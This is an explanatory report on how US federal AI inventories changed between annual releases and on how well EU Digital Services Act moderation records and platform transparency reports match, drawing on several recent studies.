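The Canadian study describes a register at a single moment. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) tracks how entries changed across three annual releases of the inventory that the White House Office of Management and Budget compiles from agencies' answers. A palimpsest is a manuscript that has been scraped clean and written over, with traces of the older text remaining. The inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025, while the number of fields rose from 10 to 62 and then fell to 36.

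First the researchers had to work out which entries described the same use of AI. The 2024 file had no identifiers, and those in the other two files had incompatible formats. The researchers began with entries from the same agency whose titles matched exactly, or nearly so. For the rest, they calculated a similarity score for every possible pair:

S = 0.72 × title + 0.20 × description + 0.08 × bureau

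Each component runs from 0 to 1. The bureau is the office within the agency. An algorithm then paired the entries one to one to maximize the total score, and the first author judged the pairs that scored high enough. "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" counted as the same use, but "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool" did not, although their titles scored 0.51.

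This produced 1,332 matches between 2024 and 2025, or 62% of the 2024 entries, and the researchers could follow 150 uses through all three releases. An unmatched use may have ended, or the agency may have renamed it. The entries that agencies rewrote most heavily are the hardest to match, so the study may well understate how much the text changed. It also relies on one person's judgement for the less obvious pairs, but only 170 of the 1,332 matches were of this kind.

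#### New questions

The 2025 form followed a new policy memorandum, issued after a change of administration. It dropped a question about whether an AI system could act without direct human involvement. In 2024, more than 60% of answers to that question had been "no". The new form also dropped questions about whether people are told that AI is involved, whether they can opt out in favour of a human, and what the agency does about differences in performance between demographic groups. Another deleted question was about documentation, which only 17% of entries in 2024 had reported as complete.

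Some of the changes increased disclosure. The new form added questions about whether operators have had training and whether a system has a fail-safe, and it replaced contract numbers with vendor names, which are much easier to use. But common commercial products moved to a separate file in which each agency ticks off the tasks it uses them for. In that file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, and none had to describe any particular use, the data involved or who checks the results.

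#### Leaving the top category

In 2024, agencies labelled a use "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" if it could significantly affect people's rights or safety. The 2025 form merged the two labels into "high-impact". Agencies have to answer the questions about impact assessments, monitoring and appeals only for deployed high-impact uses.

Of 272 matched uses that were rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, 228 became high-impact and 44, about one in six, did not. The high-impact category merges the two old ones and covers the same kinds of effects, so the new definition does not obviously explain why those 44 were left out. Another 13 uses that had been in neither category became high-impact.

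Some of the 44 may have deserved a lower label, but readers have little information to judge which ones. Agencies moved 28 straight to "not high-impact", for which the rules required no reason, and gave none for 18 of those 28. They moved the other 16 to "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", which requires a written justification.

The justifications in that category were often useless. The category had 110 entries in 2025, including some that had not been in the top category before, and the 109 justifications contained only 69 different texts. All 32 from the Department of Justice were the same sentence, which repeats the official definition and asserts that the system falls outside it. One of them was for LexisNexis Accurint, which the department moved out of the rights-impacting category even though it described the system's outputs identically in 2024 and 2025. The department had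 left the question about an impact assessment blank in 2024, and in 2025 the question no longer applied, so the missing answer disappeared without anyone having to do an assessment.

Customs and Border Protection gave a reason that a critic could dispute, which the Justice Department's sentence did not. It justified its classification of facial matching at airline check-in by saying that the system is "an option for travelers, not a requirement", and a critic could ask how easy it is to decline. Agencies also disagreed with each other about PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. In their 2025 entries, the Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact and the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

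#### Answers that disappeared

The researchers also compared answers to questions that were required for the same use in both years, so that a change in the rules could not explain a blank. Of 548 matched uses, 140 gained a description of their data and 46 lost one. Of 485 uses that required an answer about whether they involve personally identifiable information, 102 gained an answer and 90 lost one.

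Two departments account for most of this. The Department of Justice at first left the question on personal information blank in every entry that required an answer, and later answered it in all of them. The Department of Veterans Affairs went from giving nearly every required answer to leaving 159 blank. Each department probably changed how it filled in the form, since its systems are unlikely to have changed so uniformly.

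One entry that lost information was for the Care Assessment Needs Score, which Veterans Affairs calculates from patients' records. The 2024 entry listed medical conditions, laboratory results, medications and other data, and named race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status among the factors in the model. In 2025 the department left the questions on data, demographic factors and personal information blank, so a veteran could no longer learn from the current file whether race affected the score.

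#### One score, three accounts

The entries for Hurricane Score, which the Department of Homeland Security used in managing individual cases, show how much an account can change without being left blank. In 2024 the department named false positives and bias as risks and said it addressed both through error analysis during testing and by monitoring performance. It listed country of origin among the demographic factors. According to the entry, people could contest an outcome through an established process.

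By 2025 the department mentioned only false positives, and country of origin was no longer on the list. The department described the score as one of many factors, but conceded that an inaccurate score could lead to stricter or more lenient requirements for an individual. It had also changed its answer on contesting an outcome, now saying that the law precluded an appeal.

The department did not explain these changes. It may have changed the model, corrected a mistake in the earlier entry or just reworded it, and an outsider cannot tell which. The change on appeals is the most troubling, because someone who relied on the 2024 entry might have looked for a procedure that no longer existed or never had. In July 2026 the department retired Hurricane Score in an update to its inventory.

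### Fewer blanks and young registers

Defenders of registers could point to improvements in the US inventory. The share of entries left blank on whether an agency had developed a system itself or bought it fell from about one in five in 2024 to under 3% in 2025. The share that listed an AI technique rose from 44% in 2023 to 99% in 2025. These gains help anyone studying what the government buys and builds.

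But part of the improvement comes from easier questions. In 2023, agencies described techniques in their own words, sometimes naming a specific method such as regression. In 2025, they chose from a list with broad options such as "classical machine learning". Blank answers about demographic factors fell from 58% to 35%, but the number of entries that named any such factor also fell, from 65 to 36. The inventory grew by more than half over the same period. Some agencies filled the field with a general assurance that they complied with the law.

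The evidence on the most important answers is also thin, because departments had to report on appeals in both years for only 26 matched uses. Nine of these went from an answer to a blank, and one went from a blank to an answer. One department's habits could account for most of the lost answers.

A better defence of the blank fields is that the registers are new. The Dutch register opened in December 2022 with 109 descriptions from 14 organisations, according to the Algoritmeregister team. Soon afterwards, when it held 123, the responsible minister acknowledged to the lower house of parliament that only some had every field filled in. By mid-2026 the Dutch records that Das and Guha examined were more than 80% complete. Canada calls its first register a "minimum viable product" and plans to replace it by the end of 2026. Veterans Affairs supplied most of its missing answers on risk management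 after a deadline in April 2026, so some of its blanks had meant "not yet" rather than "no". It moved its remaining uses into categories that do not require these answers.

The registers being new does not explain why a government would delete a question about human involvement after asking it once, or why 32 entries would share a sentence. In the US, descriptions of systems seem to improve over time more reliably than accounts of who oversees them, but this conclusion rests on one country and two annual comparisons. Das and Guha were involved in all three register studies, and the Canadian and US papers use the same framework, so the studies' agreement on what registers neglect is less independent than it looks. But the counts of fields, blanks and reclassified uses do not depend on the framework, and a separate group, Peljto and colleagues, found comparable gaps in Germany.

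### Identifiers, versions and reasons

The easiest fix that Das and colleagues propose is to give each system a permanent public identifier, which would stay the same when an agency renamed the system or moved it to another office. If an agency merged two systems or split one, the entries would link to each other. With these identifiers, the researchers could have skipped nearly all of their matching work, and a journalist could follow a system in minutes. Version 1.0 of the Dutch standard, by contrast, dropped the field for a national identifier.

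They also want each register to keep earlier answers and retired systems visible, with their dates, and to log every question that the government adds, removes or rewords. Peljto and colleagues describe a proposed German register with a similar feature, called "bitemporal historisation". In database design, "bitemporal" means recording both when a fact was true and when someone entered it. For Hurricane Score, this could have shown whether the appeal process ended in 2025 or the department only then corrected an old error. Neither of the German platforms that Peljto and colleagues audited keeps earlier versions or requires anyone to update an entry.

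Das and colleagues would require an agency to explain each time a system moves into or out of a high-risk category. The agency would state the old and new category, the office responsible, the evidence it considered, and whether the system, the criteria or only the record had changed. Currently, US agencies can move a system straight out of the top category without giving a reason. Agencies would also have to record in the file why an answer is missing, for instance because it is late, because the law allows them to withhold it or because the question no longer applies. They would describe human oversight in terms that someone could check, such as what evidence reviewers see, how much time they have and whether they can reject the software's output.

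The office that publishes the register could maintain identifiers and old versions even if agencies were unhelpful, but useful written reasons depend on the people who write them. The Justice Department wrote its 32 identical sentences under a rule that already required a justification, and its entries still appeared in the inventory. Unless someone can send such sentences back, requiring more reasons will probably produce more identical ones.

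## How a moderation decision becomes a public record

When an online platform in the EU removes a post, it must send a notice of the decision to the person who posted it, who may want to appeal. It must also submit a public copy to the Transparency Database, which outsiders can use to study how the platform moderates.

### The notice to the user

Software both detected the text post that TikTok removed for harassment in May 2026 and decided to remove it. A platform can also learn of a post from a user's report or from a "trusted flagger", an organisation whose reports platforms must handle first. According to the European Commission's *Welcome to the DSA Transparency Database!*, 43% of decisions in the six months to early September 2026 were fully automated.

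TikTok then had to give the author a statement of reasons under Article 17 of the DSA. This duty applies whenever a platform restricts something because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. It covers removals, suspended accounts and stopped payments, and the text of Article 17 in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* also lists "demoting content", which means showing it to fewer people. Users can usually see that a post has been removed, but they may learn of a demotion only from this statement.

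The statement must be "clear and specific". It has to set out the restriction, the facts the platform relied on, any use of automation, the rule or law it applied, why the content falls under it, and how the user can seek redress. GFF, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, interprets this strictly in its *Complaint against Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* (2025), made to the Irish regulator on behalf of a Facebook user. GFF argues that a platform removing a satirical video as hate speech would have to identify the offending part and explain the violation. It alleges that Meta's explanations are too general for users to appeal effectively.

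### The copy for the public

Article 24(5) requires online platforms to send their decisions and statements of reasons to the Commission "without undue delay" and without personal data. According to the European Commission's *API and Schema*, a platform can use a web form or have its software submit up to 100 statements at once. If one statement in a batch has an error, the database rejects the whole batch. The public can search and download accepted statements starting the next day.

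Some companies must give users a notice but do not have to file a public copy. These include cloud storage and web hosting services, because they store content without spreading it to the public. EUbusiness reports that micro and small enterprises are also exempt from filing. If a small forum removes someone's post, that person should therefore get an explanation but will find no public record of it.

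How far the two records may differ is disputed. GFF argues that Article 24(5) allows platforms to leave out only personal data, and that a platform can call part of a post an insult without identifying anyone. On that reading, the public copy should also include the redress information. Brandes notes that this is the only required element of the notice that the form's documentation doesn't cover.

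The dispute also affects GFF's evidence, which came from public entries. The entries cited only section 3.2 of Facebook's terms, which covers every kind of violation. If Meta sends users more detailed notices, the entries are weak evidence that the notices are inadequate. GFF answers that the entries would then break Article 24(5). Outsiders cannot check whether the notices are more detailed, because the notices go only to users.

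### What platforms have to enter

The form has 35 fields. The table groups the main ones.

| Information | What the platform enters | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Limits on the content's visibility, payments, the service or the account | At least one |
| Ground | Illegal content, or content that breaks the platform's terms | Yes |
| Category | One of 16, such as violence or scams | Yes, but extra categories and keywords are optional |
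| Source | A user's notice, a trusted flagger, another notification or the platform's own initiative | Yes, but the notifier's identity is optional |
| Automation | Whether software detected the content, and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated | Yes |
| Territory | The European countries where the restriction applies | Yes |
| Dates | When the user posted the content and when the restriction began | Yes, but the platform leaves the end date blank if the restriction is indefinite |
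| Facts | Free text of up to 5,000 characters | Yes |
| Explanation | The rule or law, and up to 2,000 characters on why the content breaks it | Yes |
| Platform identifier | A code that the platform uses for only one statement | Yes |
| Language of the content | A two-letter code | No |

The optional fields limit what researchers can study. If a platform omits a post's language, for example, they cannot tell whether its software removes more posts in languages it handles badly. Platforms that rely on their own terms also don't have to state whether they consider the content illegal. A government that wants to know how much illegal speech a platform removes may therefore get far too low a figure.

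The required free-text fields have a maximum length but no useful minimum. Software can reject an end date that comes before the start date, but it cannot check whether a paragraph gives a reason.

### The July 2025 revision

On 1 July 2025 the Commission changed the form to match new standard rules for transparency reports, in which platforms publish their total moderation figures. The changes it lists are to categories and keywords. It added categories for cyber violence and breaches of consumer information rules, dropped those for pornography and non-consensual behaviour, and merged the keywords for misinformation, disinformation and foreign manipulation into one.

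The revision makes it harder to follow trends across that date. Researchers could previously count removals of pornography by category, but now they have to rely on keywords such as "nudity", which platforms can leave out. The old catch-all category, "Scope of platform service", became "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". This was the most reported violation in the database in early September 2026, and readers can learn from it only that the content broke some rule that the other categories do not cover.

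The number of statements on the public search page also fell, from 10.7 billion in April 2025 to 287 million in mid-July, according to copies of the page from the DSA Transparency Database and the European Commission. Platforms probably kept moderating. The later figure is a plausible total for about two weeks, so the search may have restarted with only the new form's entries.

### Finding the record of one's own case

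Under the European Commission's *Data Retention Policy* (2024), each statement stays searchable for 180 days. It remains in downloadable daily files for 540 days, after which the Commission moves the files to an offline archive. The TikTok entry from May 2026 should have left the search page in November 2026, and its daily file should go offline in late 2027. After that, the public will have only aggregate statistics, which cover five years. The Commission's *Explore Data Overview* instead gives five years for the downloadable files, so one of the two pages is probably out of date.

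Within those periods, a user could try searching for the platform identifier to compare the notice with the public copy. The European Commission's FAQ suggests that the advanced search page can filter by any field, which should include this one. The full daily files also contain the identifier, but can total several gigabytes. The Commission's *Research API*, a search service for researchers' software, accepts identifiers too, but users have to request access. A separate lookup tool requires a filing token and only confirms whether a statement exists.

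The bigger obstacle is that users may not know their identifier, because Article 17 doesn't require platforms to put it in the notice. In the Commission's sample entry from Amazon, a string of 128 letters and digits appears to be the identifier, and nobody could guess it.

Without the identifier, a user can narrow the search by platform, date and type of content. This might work for a marketplace that removes a few listings a day, but is unlikely to work for TikTok, where different posts can have almost identical explanations and the search page displays only the first 10,000 results. DSA Lookup's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes an unofficial search engine that makes Discord's filings easier to search, but users may still not recognise their own cases.

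Platforms have a good reason to use meaningless codes, because a username or the address of a post would let anyone link the removal to a person. But since the platform chooses the code, it could print the code in the notice it sends to the affected user and tell no one else whose it is. This would take very little work and would let users check whether the public copy matches what the platform told them.

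### Ten questions for a decision record

The TikTok entry had every required field filled in, yet it didn't show what was wrong with the post. By Brandes's standard, someone who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these four abilities. A question belongs on the list if a record that answered only the other nine would leave the reader unable to do one of these things.

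Brandes then graded the Commission's form on whether it has a place for each answer, and checked what platforms had written in 25 real entries. The last column shows how many of those entries contain a full answer.

| Question | Does the form have a place for the answer? | Full answers in 25 entries |
|---|---|---|
| What was claimed, and by whom? | Partly | 7 |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | No | 0 |
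| On what material did someone decide it? | Yes | 7 |
| Who or what decided? | Yes | 25 |
| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | Yes | 7 |
| What was the result, and where and how long does it hold? | Yes | 25 |
| What does the decision not establish? | Partly | 0 |
| What must stay true for the decision to hold? | No | 1 |
| Can someone work through the decision again? | No | 0 |
| Where, and on what grounds, can someone challenge it? | No | 0 |

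The harassment post helps explain the less obvious questions. The matter might still have been open because the author was quoting an insult to complain about it. The removal shows only that TikTok thinks the post broke a rule, not that the post was illegal. The only full answer in the sample to the question of what must stay true came from a platform that told a host they could return to short-term lets by updating the registration information.

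Some of the form's four "no" grades are not faults. The public cannot work through a decision without seeing the post, and Brandes accepts that a database built for transparency at scale may leave out the route for a challenge. The grades also depend on the judgement of Brandes alone, who wrote the questions with his own earlier record format in mind and corrected three of the ten grades along the way.

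### What 25 entries said

For the real entries, Brandes put the database's 396 platforms in random order and took the first entry listed for 2 November 2026 from each, skipping platforms with none, until there were 25 entries. Two came from later dates because of database errors. The platforms included Reddit, Airbnb and several national marketplaces.

In 18 of the 25 entries, no free text explained why the item broke the rule, even though the form has a field for that. Fifteen of the 18 restated the rule or category, described the process or named no rule. The other three named a narrower rule but did not identify what in the item had broken it.

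The count depends on what qualifies as a reason. One platform rejected a photograph for a "Photo Quality Issue", which is more specific than a general breach of its terms but doesn't show whether the picture was blurred or too dark. Brandes includes this as a reason in the main count. If a reason must include a fact about the particular item, 24 of the 25 entries lack one. The exception, for a browser extension, listed two permissions that the extension requested but did not use.

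The sample is small and a poor guide to the whole database, which listed more than 4.7 billion statements in mid-November 2026. Each platform supplied one entry, so a small marketplace counted as much as a social network with millions of removals. A language model coded the entries, a second one reviewed the coding and Brandes checked the results, but no independent person repeated the work. Brandes also adopted the stricter reading only after 13 entries had been read.

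Still, the finding is hard to dismiss, because even the more generous reading gives 18 entries, and the prediction in the study's written plan was that most entries would explain how the rule applied. The finding also fits GFF's description of Facebook's entries. Neither source covers the notices that users received, so some of the users affected in those 18 cases may have had a proper explanation.

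### Four ways for a record to fail

Brandes distinguishes four properties of a record that are easy to confuse: conformance (someone filled in the form correctly), adequacy (the answers are specific enough to use), fidelity (the record is accurate) and merits (the decision was right). A record can fail on any one of these while meeting the other three.

Suppose a marketplace rightly removes a counterfeit handbag and truthfully explains which logo the seller copied, but its software puts a space in the platform identifier. The database rejects the statement because that field allows only letters, digits, hyphens and underscores. Although the only error is in the format, the public can't see the statement until the marketplace fixes its software and files again.

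One of the 25 entries is inadequate because the required field for the facts contains only the word "VIDE", French for "empty". The entry still passes a check for blank fields. The removal may have been justified and the rest of the entry true, but a reader learns nothing about the facts.

Another entry shows how a required field can produce a false answer. The team that made the decision didn't know when the user had posted the content, so the platform entered the date of the decision instead to upload the statement. A false date like this can appear beside a clear explanation of a correct decision. The platform admitted the substitution in the entry's text, but otherwise there would have been no sign of it.

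Brandes illustrates a wrong decision with an invented example from a register of clinical trials. Under the rule, a change to what a trial measures needs review if the researchers made it after they began enrolling patients. A system flags a change made before the study started. The record is complete and truthful, and it includes both dates, so anyone who compares them can see that the system misapplied the rule. Readers can rarely detect such errors in the DSA database, because it doesn't include the moderated post.

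Conformance is the only property that software can fully check, and a human reader has to judge adequacy. Testing fidelity requires outside evidence. For very large platforms, some of it could come from the yearly independent audits required by Article 37 of the DSA. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, these audits cover the duties in Articles 17 and 24, and platforms must give auditors access to all relevant data. An auditor could therefore compare public entries with the platform's internal logs.

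But a platform writes its own logs too. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues, in which one person described records that had been changed in bulk before an audit and changed back afterwards. Outsiders without access to the logs can still compare the database with the totals in platforms' transparency reports. If the two disagree, at least one needs explaining.

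## Whether the records match what platforms did

Very large platforms publish information about their moderation in the Transparency Database and in transparency reports that give six-month totals. Anyone can check whether the number of records in the database for a period matches the total in the report. This is the only check outsiders can make on the database as a whole.

Comparing a platform's records with its own report is a limited check because both may contain the same errors. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts in a month, but a software fault keeps 200 of the removals out of its log. If the platform produces both the records and the report from that log, both will show 800 removals and the comparison won't reveal the missing 200. Similarly, if the log wrongly attributes a decision to a person, both will repeat the mistake.

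A mismatch is more informative, but it doesn't show which figure is wrong. Both may even be right, if the platform counted different things.

### The first hundred days

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) made the first systematic comparison in *The DSA Transparency Database*. They checked all 353.12 million records that eight social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days, to 2 January 2024, against each platform's latest transparency report. The reports had no common format and mostly covered earlier months, so only some of the figures were comparable.

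X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies. It reported about 2.05 million actions for the 54 days to 20 October 2023, nearly all of them against accounts, and attributed 74% of the account actions to automation. Over the 100 days of the study it filed only 466,400 records, and it marked every one as involving no automation. It also dated every decision to the day the content appeared. Human moderators could perhaps make 4,700 decisions a day, but it is hard to believe that they made every one on the day the content was posted. X labelled 99.8% of the items as synthetic media, the category for content such as AI-generated images, although 95% of the account actions in its report concerned spam and manipulation.

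Kaushal and colleagues also found that X never reported automated detection or decisions. Their sample covered 131 million records from ten days in November 2023, including those from shops and app stores. They found it hard to tell whether a platform with few records had broken the law, though they thought a low number could be a sign of questionable compliance in some cases.

Other platforms had smaller problems. TikTok reported that software had removed 45% of the non-advertising content it took down, but the share in the database was 95%. TikTok's report covered only September 2023, so the two figures describe mostly different weeks, but the true share is unlikely to have doubled that quickly.

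Facebook and Instagram reported that software had removed 94% and 98% respectively of the ordinary posts they took down, yet neither marked any record as fully automated. They marked most as "partially" automated. Meta, which owns both, has people check its software's accuracy and may have counted that as human involvement. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci disagree with counting it, because nobody takes part in the individual removal.

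At least one error looks unintentional. Snapchat credited several hundred records to trusted flaggers at a time when no organisation in the EU had that status. The company runs its own programme under the same name and probably confused the two.

### Instagram's totals

In *From Reports to Reality*, Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) examined only Instagram, testing its figures for three kinds of consistency. The numbers within one document should add up (internal consistency), different documents should agree about the same period (external consistency), and readers should be able to compare one period with the next (historical consistency).

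The first report failed the internal test. Instagram reported 76,298,413 removals in total, but the twelve categories it named, from nudity to firearms, add up to only 4,898,143. The other 71.4 million, or 94% of the total, had no category. Instagram labelled the first figure "Total (including other violations)", so the gap may not be an arithmetical error, but readers could not learn why Instagram had removed most of the content. In the second report, Instagram added a line for spam, with 29.6 million removals, and the unexplained remainder shrank to 1.4 million, so most of the earlier 71.4 million was probably spam too.

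Mistakes are easy to make in this kind of work. Sekwenz and colleagues put the remainder in the fourth report at 147,746, but the figures in their table leave 92,702.

The external test compared the account terminations Instagram reported with those in the database. Instagram reported 17,991,379 for April to September 2024, while the database had 12,560,641, about 30% fewer. In the next report, Instagram gave 18.5 million, but the database had 23.7 million. Missing records alone could not explain that surplus. One possible cause is that Instagram reports "terminations" but files records of "account restrictions", which could include temporary suspensions.

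According to Sekwenz and colleagues, Instagram acknowledged in its 2024 risk assessment that it generated some of the records afterwards from its logs. They add that the company's auditors found no fully standardised process for reconciling the records with the reports.

The historical test was no more reassuring, as Instagram's total removals fell by 51%, then 67%, then 44% from one report to the next, and Instagram didn't explain why. Nearly all of the second fall came from spam, which dropped from 29.6 million removals to 5.2 million. Spammers may have posted less, or Instagram may have changed how it caught or counted spam.

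### A common format for reports

Until 2025 each company designed its own transparency report. The European Commission's *Commission harmonises transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act* describes reports that varied widely in format and in how companies interpreted the categories, and that covered different periods. Since 1 July 2025 companies have had to collect their figures for a common, machine-readable template, whose categories match the revised ones in the database. When the first harmonised reports appeared, the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) said the change would allow consistency checks "at scale".

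Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) carried out those checks in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms Under the Digital Services Act*. They collected all 630.27 million records that the same eight platforms filed in the second half of 2025 and compared them with the new reports for those six months. They rated each platform on timeliness, consistency, completeness and formatting, and no platform was adequate on all four.

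#### Late records

Platforms must file records "without undue delay". LinkedIn and Snapchat filed every day, usually on the day of the decision, and YouTube generally took a day. X's median delay was 30.9 days and TikTok's was 17.6. X filed nothing on 52 of the 184 days, and TikTok filed nothing on 36. Pinterest stopped filing for 16 days in October, then caught up within about a week.

A late record may still be accurate, but a journalist who looks for it in the week of the decision won't find it and might wrongly conclude that the platform did nothing.

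#### Missing records

The researchers then compared the two sources' counts of actions that each platform took on its own initiative because content or accounts broke its terms. These actions make up most moderation, and the two counts should be about the same.

YouTube's records do not match the actions it reported. Excluding advertisements, it filed about 170,000 such records but reported 29.95 million actions, about 176 times as many. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci express the gap as the natural logarithm of this ratio, which is about 5.2. On their scale, 0 means perfect agreement. Equal gaps in either direction get scores of equal size, so a report with twice as many actions as the database scores 0.69, and one with half as many scores −0.69.

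| Platform | Records in the database (millions) | Actions in the report (millions) | Report divided by database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | 0.93 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 | 0.99 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | 1.05 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | 1.09 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | 1.5 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | 27 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | 29 |
| YouTube, other content | 0.17 | 29.95 | 176 |
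| X | None | 20.87 | – |

Facebook's two accounts of its moderation agree closely, with a score of −0.07, and so do Instagram's, with a score of +0.05. A platform can therefore produce compatible accounts on a very large scale, although Facebook's 7% difference still amounts to 12 million actions.

A platform with a low ratio can also have a large gap. TikTok's ratio was 1.5 and YouTube's was 176, but TikTok reported 89.5 million more actions than it filed, a shortfall three times as large as YouTube's.

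X has no ratio because it filed no records of this kind. Its filings had changed little since 2023. All of its roughly 220,000 records concerned illegal content. X labelled almost all of them as synthetic media and mentioned automation in practically none. Its transparency report was much better than its records, and the researchers suspect that separate teams prepare the two.

The figures for actions that followed an outside notice of illegal content were no more consistent. Snapchat filed 1,755,538 records of such actions but reported taking 2,961. X reported 388,095 but filed no records under that heading, perhaps because it attributed its records on illegal content to an unspecified kind of notice.

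#### Conflicting labels

A platform's report and its records can give similar totals but describe the actions differently. YouTube's two totals for advertisements differ by less than 2%, but YouTube attributed a far larger share of the actions to software in its report than in its records. The study measures this gap with Cohen's *h*, a statistic for comparing two proportions that runs from 0 to about 3.14. The value for YouTube's advertisements was 1.5, about the same as for a difference between 100% and 54%.

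The totals for Facebook and Instagram match well, but they still had no fully automated records, despite reporting extensive automation. The two sources therefore differ on how often Meta lets software decide alone. TikTok had improved on this point. It marked about 91% of its records as fully automated, and the share of its own-initiative actions that it attributed to software was now fairly close in the two sources.

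### Accuracy, precision and recall

Matching totals would not show whether the platforms had removed the right posts. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* reports that Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter in late 2024, to 66.6 million. Users may have posted more of it, or the software may have become better at finding it or more likely to act against innocent pictures. Appeals stayed level while successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that wrongful removals increased. But many people never appeal, so measuring the error rate requires someone to judge each post in a sample.

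Such a sample yields three common measures. Suppose 100 posts in a sample of 1,000 break the rules, and software removes 50 posts, 45 of them correctly.

- Precision is the share of removed posts that did break the rules: 45 out of 50, or 90%.
- Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software removed: 45 out of 100, or 45%.
- Accuracy is the share of all posts that the software handled correctly. It rightly removed 45 and rightly left 895 alone, so its accuracy is 94%.

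Software with low precision removes posts that users were entitled to publish, and software with low recall leaves harmful posts up. Accuracy can be high despite either problem when violations are rare. Software that removed nothing from this sample would still be 90% accurate.

The harmonised template requires platforms to report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation. Facebook reported accuracy of 100%, precision of 96% and recall of 52%. The recall figure means that its software missed almost half of the violations, which the accuracy figure did not show.

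YouTube's recall was 0.9996 for advertisements and 0.0015 for other content. Taken literally, the second figure means its software caught 15 of every 10,000 violations in that content.

The low figure is compatible with the 98.9% accuracy and 86% precision that YouTube gave for the same content. If about 1.1% of the items broke the rules and the software missed nearly all of them, it would still be right about 98.9% of the time. But the low figure is hard to reconcile with the *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) from Google, YouTube's owner. That report covers the first half of 2025 and states that automated systems detect the overwhelming majority of violating content.

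The explanation may be a form-filling error. In that earlier report, Google measured how well YouTube's automated systems worked by the share of video views that went to violating videos. In the second quarter of 2025 this was 0.14% to 0.15%, and 0.15% written as a decimal is 0.0015. If someone entered this number in the field for recall, a good result would appear as very poor recall. This is only a guess, and the match could be a coincidence.

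Platforms must also break the figures down by the EU's 24 official languages. For example, Google estimated that automated moderation on Google Maps in early 2025 was 93% accurate in English but 72% accurate in Maltese. In the harmonised reports, however, only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither breakdown. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content.

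Davy argues that the DSA should require evaluations of moderation as a whole, including decisions by people, not only of automated systems. Meta has since gone a little further voluntarily. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) includes the first data it has published on the precision of its enforcement worldwide. But the platforms calculate all of these figures themselves, and readers cannot re-examine the posts.

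### Innocent causes

Some mismatches probably come from counting different units. Google reported 52.57 million own-initiative actions on YouTube content for the first half of 2025, not counting advertisements. Of these, 9.69 million were videos and posts removed because YouTube had terminated the whole channel. If YouTube files one record for a terminated channel but reports every video on it, the report will have a much higher total. But this can't explain most of the gap later that year. Subtracting the same share, 18%, from the 29.95 million actions would leave more than 24 million.

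The categories may differ too. Google counts a removal as its own initiative even if an ordinary user flagged the video, but in the database a platform can list a user's notification as the source. However, YouTube filed only 51.88 million records of any kind, including 48.98 million own-initiative actions on advertisements. Even if the other 2.9 million all concerned ordinary content, they would cover only a tenth of what YouTube reported. Similarly, Snapchat filed only 2.45 million records in total but reported 19.79 million own-initiative actions.

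An exemption in the DSA could matter more. Under Article 17, platforms don't owe users a statement of reasons for deceptive, high-volume commercial content (roughly, commercial spam). A platform could therefore lawfully report millions of spam removals and file no records of them. This might explain much of the early gap at X, but not why X filed no records for breaches of its terms, or why it labelled nearly everything it did file as synthetic media.

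Filing delays have a smaller effect. The researchers counted records by filing date, so they left out late December decisions filed in January. June decisions filed late would have offset part of that loss. TikTok's median delay was about a tenth of the half-year, but it reported 53% more actions than it filed.

Some errors are accidental. Google corrected its figures on YouTube comment removals for the third quarter of 2023 because of bugs, according to *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, its log of revisions to a separate, voluntary report. Google also now counts a channel only once, even if it has broken several rules.

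Unclear guidance probably explains some of the conflicting labels. Meta's choice of "partially automated" is defensible only if checking a sample of removals counts as human involvement. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci want the Commission to define such terms more precisely. They also propose that software check each report against the template before publication. This would have caught TikTok's use of "ie", the code for Ireland, instead of the required "ga", the code for the Irish language, but it would not have caught a false number that looked plausible.

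When the two sources disagree, the transparency report is usually more complete but not necessarily correct, because these reports also contain strange figures. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million inhabitants. Even with 8.5 million businesses and 2 million monthly tourists added to the population, the figure is 65% too high. Google attributed possible overcounting to the limits of tracking people across devices, although the figure covers only users who had signed in. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci do not claim to know which source is more accurate, and they point out that neither would reveal an action missing from both.

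Auditors with access to internal data are better placed to check the records, but their work has not settled whether the records match what platforms did. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) sets out the company's response to its auditors' recommendations for the year to May 2025. The recommendations covered areas such as terms and conditions, notices and trusted flaggers, but none addressed Article 17 or Article 24(5). The auditors may have found nothing wrong with the records, or may not have compared them with the transparency reports. The audited year also ended before the months in which YouTube's figures differed by a factor of 176.

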